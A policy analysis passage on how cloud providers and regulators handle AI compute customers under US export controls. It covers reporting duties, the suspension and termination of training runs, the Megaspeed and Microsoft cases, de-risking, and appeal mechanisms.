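BIS's January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China comes closer to requiring a list of cloud customers. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must give BIS the names of intended remote users located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is located there.

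Malaysia's planned law would require data centers to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import, but only for chips that fall under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post. The trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, but the minister said it would collect customer information "on an ongoing basis". A Malaysian statute would also deal with the confidentiality agreements in a way that an American rule can't, because it would make disclosure a legal requirement in the operator's own country.

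| Reporting duty | Who files | How often | Does it identify cloud customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry reports to BIS | Chip foundries | Every quarter | No, it identifies chip designers |
| Monthly reports under the remote-access rule | Chip exporters | Every month | Unclear |
| Remote-user lists for licensed sales to China | Chip exporters | For a licensed sale | Yes, if they have ties to the listed places |
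| Malaysia's planned law | Data centers | "On an ongoing basis" | Apparently, where the chips are under US controls |

The Malaysian plan has two weak points. Colocation operators may not know who uses the chips in their buildings, as the analyst Royce Tan pointed out. The ministry collecting the information would also have mixed motives, because it is responsible for attracting investment. Data centers made up 35 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so officials may be reluctant to find problems with a large investor's main tenant.

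### How much reporting adds

Supporters of reporting can argue that it adds more information than any other check, because it gives the government facts that only the provider has. This is largely true of routine reports, which take little work because the provider already has the facts on file. From these reports, BIS could learn within weeks which companies were renting the most compute and when their contracts began.

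The government can also combine reports from different providers. If a company rents 400 H100s from each of two providers, each provider sees a customer well below the remote-access rule's threshold of 758, but an official with both reports can see that the company rents 800. This works only if routine reporting starts below that threshold, perhaps at 200 chips, and both providers give the same registration number for the customer.

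Tencent's reported rental in Japan is the strongest example supporting the claim. If BIS didn't know who was using Datasection's chips, it would have learned this without an investigation under a duty to report large sub-customers by name. But that duty would not have revealed a hidden owner that Datasection had never discovered.

If a routine report already gives the chip count and dates, an event report adds only the timing and size of a training run, which matter mainly for early warning of frontier AI. A suspicion report can add the most about a single customer because it includes the provider's reasons for concern, but it is also the report that a provider with a $70 million contract has the strongest reason not to file.

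If it leaked, a complete file on the world's largest AI customers would show competitors and foreign intelligence services who was training what, where and on how many chips. FinCEN's database is equally sensitive, and in 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 SARs leaked from inside the Treasury. Tan thinks Malaysia's immediate priority should be a secure and confidential way for operators to report. BIS could limit the damage from a leak by collecting only company names, registration numbers, parent companies, chip counts and dates, and leaving detailed usage records with the providers until it had a reason to ask for them.

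## Refusing, suspending and ending service

After reporting a training run to BIS, the provider still has to decide whether to keep serving the customer, because the report doesn't stop the run. Turning away a new applicant is easiest, because the provider hasn't promised the applicant anything and companies are mostly free to choose their customers. It is much harder to remove a customer that has a signed contract, data on the machines and a job in progress.

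### From delay to cut-off

A provider can respond in at least five ways, which the table lists from mildest to harshest. No cloud regulation specifies the grounds for each response or who should decide on it, so the last two columns give one workable arrangement.

| Step | What the provider does | Ground it would need | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds back new chips until the customer answers | Missing information | Compliance staff |
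| Capped capacity | Freezes or reduces the number of chips | Information still missing after a deadline, or an unexplained change of use | Head of compliance |
| Suspension | Stops all jobs but keeps the data | Good evidence of a false statement, or no answer to a question that decides whether the service is lawful | Senior manager outside sales |
| Termination with wind-down | Ends service after a notice period and lets the customer take its data | A confirmed false statement, or a legal ban that takes effect later | Senior manager, with legal advice |
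| Immediate cut-off | Stops everything at once and freezes the data | A prohibited party, or imminent harm | Whoever is on duty, with senior review within a day |

Delaying new capacity disrupts the customer least because existing workloads keep running. It is a sufficient response to most cases of missing documents, provided the customer wants more chips.

A cap could also let a provider serve a restricted-country company without a license. The remote-access rule's threshold falls between 757 and 758 H100s, so a cap of 757 chips would be enough if BIS counts each such company separately. A cap also leaves more time before a training run finishes. If the Canadian start-up dropped from 4,000 chips to 757, a 90-day run would take nearly 16 months.

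Suspension does limited damage to a training run because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. With an hour's warning, the start-up could save a checkpoint and later resume training from it.

Immediate cut-off is appropriate when a customer is using rented machines to attack a hospital, and an engineer should be able to do it at any hour without executive approval. It is also appropriate for a confirmed match with a sanctions list, because the government has in effect made the decision and the provider only has to make sure it has the right company. Waiting is risky in that case because, as Mondaq (2026) explains, most export-control and sanctions rules impose strict liability, so a company can violate them without knowing or intending it.

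### What the contracts say

The hyperscalers' standard terms already allow most of these steps. Amazon Web Services can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. It can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law. Google Cloud normally gives a customer 24 hours to fix a breach of its acceptable use policy before suspending service, but can suspend service immediately if it believes the law requires it.

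Amazon normally keeps a former customer's data for 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it, but does not promise this to customers whose agreements it ended for cause, who are the most likely to need it. Microsoft's standard terms keep data available for 90 days after a subscription ends.

Customers renting thousands of chips usually negotiate their own contracts, most of which are confidential. According to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus, 96 percent of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts, which typically last two to five years and oblige the customer to pay whether or not it uses the chips. The provider presumably can't end such a contract on 30 days' notice either. Standard terms also don't appear to let a provider suspend a customer for failing to document a shareholder. A provider that wants this power has to write it into the contract, as Katten advises data centers to do.

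The EU's Data Act has given customers a right to switch cloud providers since September 2025. Providers can't require more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, and must help with it and keep the service running in the meantime. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the move can take up to seven months. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

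The Data Act wrote these rules for customers who want to leave, not those a provider wants to remove, but they could still obstruct a check. If the Dutch company whose chips seemed to be training a model gave notice that it was switching providers on the day its provider asked who the client was, the provider would appear to owe it continued service and help with moving the model. A contract could address this by letting the provider suspend a customer for not answering a question, even after the customer has given notice, but no court seems to have tested such a clause.

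### Megaspeed's landlords

Megaspeed lost its suppliers and landlords one at a time. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), US investigators asked Nvidia for its records on the company in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month.

Bridge Data Centres, a colocation operator owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, acted about eight months later. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge told its lenders in a February 2026 letter that it had given all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed in Malaysia to Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles. That is enough electricity for roughly 50,000 H100s and their servers. Bridge gave no reason in the letter and declined to comment.

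Bridge had a strong financial reason to avoid trouble because it had recently borrowed $2.8 billion and was seeking billions more. It could act without proving that Megaspeed had smuggled anything, which Megaspeed denies. This worked well to protect a loan but did much less for export control, because a colocation tenant owns its servers and can take them when it leaves. Nvidia had seen huge numbers of servers at Bridge's site the previous autumn, and what happened to them afterwards isn't publicly known.

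In the clearest 2026 case of a provider ending service to a large AI customer, the provider acted after the government did. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that DayOne, a Singaporean data center company, began contacting its lenders on 24 November, immediately after the United States put Megaspeed and Speedmatrix on the Entity List. DayOne told the lenders it would end Speedmatrix's contracts for 18 megawatts within 90 days.

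An Entity List entry restricts what a company can buy. It doesn't expressly forbid a landlord from selling that company electricity, though Mondaq warns that hosting restricted chips or users can expose even a foreign data center to liability. DayOne also had other reasons to act, because it had put a multibillion-dollar US share offering on hold and investors reportedly wanted it to remove every link to Megaspeed before the offering went ahead.

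A 90-day wind-down gives a landlord time to collect information that investigators could use. DayOne could count Speedmatrix's servers, record their serial numbers and ask where they are going. A tenant thrown out overnight might leave no such record. But a tenant could also use the 90 days to hide its servers.

### Microsoft, Nayara and Unit 8200

Microsoft made two better-documented cuts in 2025, neither of which involved a training cluster.

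Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data even though it had fully paid for its licenses (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It turned to an Indian company, Rediff, so its employees could communicate.

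Nayara sued for breach of contract, and the Delhi High Court sent Microsoft formal notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the next hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Thyagarajan (2025) reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the judge let Nayara withdraw its request because the services were back, and left it free to return to court. The court therefore never decided whether EU sanctions justified a suspension in India, although Nayara said the court had ruled in its favor.

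Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about "service continuity", according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). If it could lawfully restore the service within days, it could perhaps have raised the same questions with the EU before cutting Nayara off. Even freezing the account while leaving old files readable would have done less harm.

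The second case began on 6 August 2025, when *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and in late September disabled some of the services. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had never looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records and its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The records showed, among other things, how much storage Israel's ministry of defense was using in the Netherlands.

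Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. This is good evidence that a provider can enforce a rule about use without reading a customer's data. But the usage records hadn't prompted the review. Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information the company couldn't access.

Microsoft made its decision seven weeks after the article. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon Web Services instead, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to *The Guardian*'s questions about this. If the report is right, there was little left for Microsoft to stop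 by the time it had established the facts.

### Losing chips and losing a model

A company that loses its rented chips can still have a model. If the Canadian start-up gets a copy of its files out, it can continue elsewhere, though finding another 4,000 connected chips might take months.

A company that only uses another developer's model over the internet never has the model's files, so if the developer ends its access, it must adapt its product to a different model. That can be quick if a good substitute exists. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, which makes AI coding software, after reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. Windsurf stayed in business by buying some access to Claude through other companies and steering users to other models.

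Cutting off compute can also take a model away from people who did nothing wrong. If a neocloud suspends the software company that serves 6,000 businesses from 3,000 chips, all 6,000 lose their AI assistant. Before suspending such a customer, a provider should therefore find out whether it can stop only the suspicious job.

Model developers apply ownership rules too. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any company that is more than 50 percent owned by companies from places where it doesn't offer its services, including China. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore might therefore be able to rent chips but not use Claude.

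### An unknown shareholder on day 45

Suppose the Canadian start-up is halfway through a 90-day training run on its 4,000 H100s in a Norwegian data center. An early investor has just sold its 12 percent stake to a company in the British Virgin Islands, and the start-up can't find out who owns that company. The start-up's founders, employees and several well-known funds hold the rest of its shares.

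A 12 percent shareholder is unlikely to be the start-up's ultimate parent, so the service probably doesn't need a license. But without the owner's name, the data center can't fully answer its chip supplier's questions about this customer, which could delay its next shipment of chips.

The provider should first ask for the shareholders' agreement, which the start-up has. If the stake carries only ordinary votes and dividends, the provider could let the run finish but refuse to supply more chips until somebody identifies the owner. The buyer's identity matters much more if the buyer can also choose two directors or has a right to the finished model. In that case, the provider could set a ten-day deadline and suspend the run if nobody has identified the owner by then.

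At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $192,000 a day. A mistaken two-week suspension would waste about $2.7 million of computing time. If the provider instead ended the contract and deleted the checkpoints, the start-up would lose all $8.6 million of work done so far, as well as the time it took to find another cluster.

Continuing wrongly could also be expensive. Mondaq puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. If that value is the rent for the remaining 45 days, the penalty could reach $17.3 million. Counting only these costs, the provider should stop the run when

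chance that continuing is unlawful > cost of stopping wrongly ÷ (cost of stopping wrongly + cost of continuing wrongly)

The cutoff is about 13 percent for the two-week suspension and 33 percent for termination with deletion. A flag that is right 14 percent of the time, like the one in the earlier example, would barely justify the suspension and would fall far short of justifying deletion. The chance is probably far below both cutoffs for a 12 percent stake with no special rights.

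The calculation leaves out the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. If a government thought that a restricted company would do $200 million of damage by getting this model, it would want service suspended even if the chance of that happening were little more than 1 percent. The calculation also adds together costs that fall on different companies. The provider would pay the penalty, while the customer would pay for a mistaken suspension. Amazon's standard terms, for example, keep the customer responsible for fees while service is suspended. A provider that charges for idle chips has little reason to hurry its review. The contract could require the provider to stop charging from the day the customer gives a satisfactory answer, and to refund charges from earlier in the suspension if it had no good reason to suspend.

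During a suspension, the provider also has to decide what to do with the checkpoint, the saved copy of the customer's partly trained model. Releasing it could give the model to a company that shouldn't have it, and deleting it could ruin an honest company. The provider can avoid both risks by keeping the checkpoint and blocking access to it. A checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which costs a few tens of dollars a month to store. Blocking access won't help if the customer has already downloaded a copy.

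A provider will sometimes have to stop service even though the customer has answered every question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that, for services already running, applying for a BIS license by the February 2027 deadline isn't enough. A slow decision by BIS could therefore interrupt a run it would have approved.

### Reasons and secrecy

A customer can't correct a mistake unless the provider explains it. But an explanation may reveal that the provider has filed a suspicion report, which would have to stay secret.

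In most cases the provider can explain the problem without mentioning a report. If it tells the start-up "We can't verify who owns 12 percent of your company", the start-up knows what to fix, and the provider would say the same thing whether or not it had reported anyone. Under its standard terms, Google will tell a suspended customer the basis for the suspension on request, unless the law prohibits it. British banks must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing a payment account opened since April 2026, with exceptions for cases such as suspected crime.

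The conflict is harder to avoid when the only evidence is a confidential warning from BIS. The provider could then tell the customer that it was acting on legal grounds. It could also show the warning to an independent reviewer who had promised to keep it secret, so the customer would at least know that someone outside the provider had read it.

Investigators may also prefer that the provider keep serving a suspect customer. American police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep a suspect's account open so they can track the money, and the bank can refuse. The same request would be riskier for a training run, because the customer might finish the model while investigators watched.

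### When providers drop whole groups

Banks often find it easier to drop a whole group of customers, a practice known as de-risking, than to assess each one. In 2018 the GAO estimated that about 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering concerns. About the same share had limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attracted extra regulatory oversight. Some of those customers were surely laundering money, so the figures don't show how many closures were mistakes.

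Banks have similarly retreated from international business. Rice, von Peter and Boar, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though cross-border payments grew. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. This is consistent with banks responding to risk, but an honest importer in such a country may lose access to international banking because of its location.

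The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking identified profitability as the main reason for it. A small charity that sends money to Somalia may not earn a bank enough to pay for the extra checks. On that reasoning, a cloud provider is fairly unlikely to drop a $70 million compute customer.

Customers just above the remote-access rule's threshold are more likely to be refused. A Singaporean start-up that rents 800 H100s for a week pays its provider about $269,000, less than one $370,000 penalty. A neocloud with a waiting list might refuse every young company with a Chinese investor. Its lenders may also push it to be stricter. After Bridge removed Megaspeed, American banks that had lent to its Malaysian site tightened the wording of their loan documents, according to Hindustan Times.

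A government could discourage this by asking providers to record a reason specific to each large customer they refuse. A provider could cite a customer's refusal to say whether its Chinese shareholder appoints directors, but having a Chinese shareholder would not be enough on its own. BIS could then check how often each provider refuses customers from a given country. A provider could still invent reasons, but it would have to do so repeatedly and in writing.

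### Appeals, rivals and laxer providers

Even when a provider records its reasons for a refusal well, it is still a private company deciding whether another business may continue, usually without a hearing. Nayara got into court within days, but it was a large company with senior lawyers. A start-up with two months of cash left may go bankrupt before a judge reads its claim.

Published standards would let customers see in advance which documents they needed and how long they had to produce them. A manager who hadn't taken part in the decision could review a suspension within two working days. An outside panel of, say, an engineer, an export lawyer and an accountant could hear an appeal within two weeks. The panel would have to act quickly because a 90-day training run could be over before ordinary arbitration began.

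Companies that the government has listed face a slower process. *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (Mediafax, 2026) reports that Alibaba calls the listing of its subsidiary Apex unjustified and says it will use every legal means to defend itself. Under BIS's regulations, a committee of government departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove it only by unanimous vote. A private panel couldn't overrule a listing and could decide only whether the provider had identified the right company and handled its data fairly.

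Providers might also use the checks to get rid of competitors. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf shows that an AI company may not want to supply a business its rival is about to own, although that wasn't a due diligence decision. A cloud company with its own models could keep a competing developer from getting service by repeatedly asking for more documents. An appeals panel could compare the developer's treatment with that of similar customers that don't compete with the provider.

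The same concern applies to chip suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* refers to a report that Nvidia had told cloud providers they could lease its chips only to customers Nvidia approved. If that is accurate, Nvidia could exclude a developer from many clouds at once, including a developer designing chips to compete with Nvidia's.

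A refused customer can also go to a provider that asks for less information, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do when it left Microsoft. This can also happen without any public dispute. It isn't clear whether Bridge or DayOne knew that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but they could have learned this from a shared record of refusals.

Britain has long had a shared record of this kind for fraud, run by the nonprofit Cifas, through which several hundred banks and other companies share fraud cases. A member must have evidence strong enough to take to the police before it files an entry. Entries can stay on record for six years. The person named can complain to the member and to Cifas, and often to an ombudsman after that. This protection matters because one entry can make it very hard to open a bank account anywhere.

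A register for compute would need at least as much care, because a refused customer would have far fewer other providers to try. It could record facts rather than judgments, such as "withdrew in March after a question about a 12 percent shareholder", and delete the entry once the customer had answered. An independent body would have to run it, since competitors that agreed on whom to refuse could break antitrust law. Customers should be able to see their own entries, except where that would expose a secret report.

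The register would cover only the providers that joined it. A neocloud in a country with no such rules could ignore the register and might even advertise that it asked customers no questions. The remote-access rule would pressure that neocloud only while it wanted more American chips.
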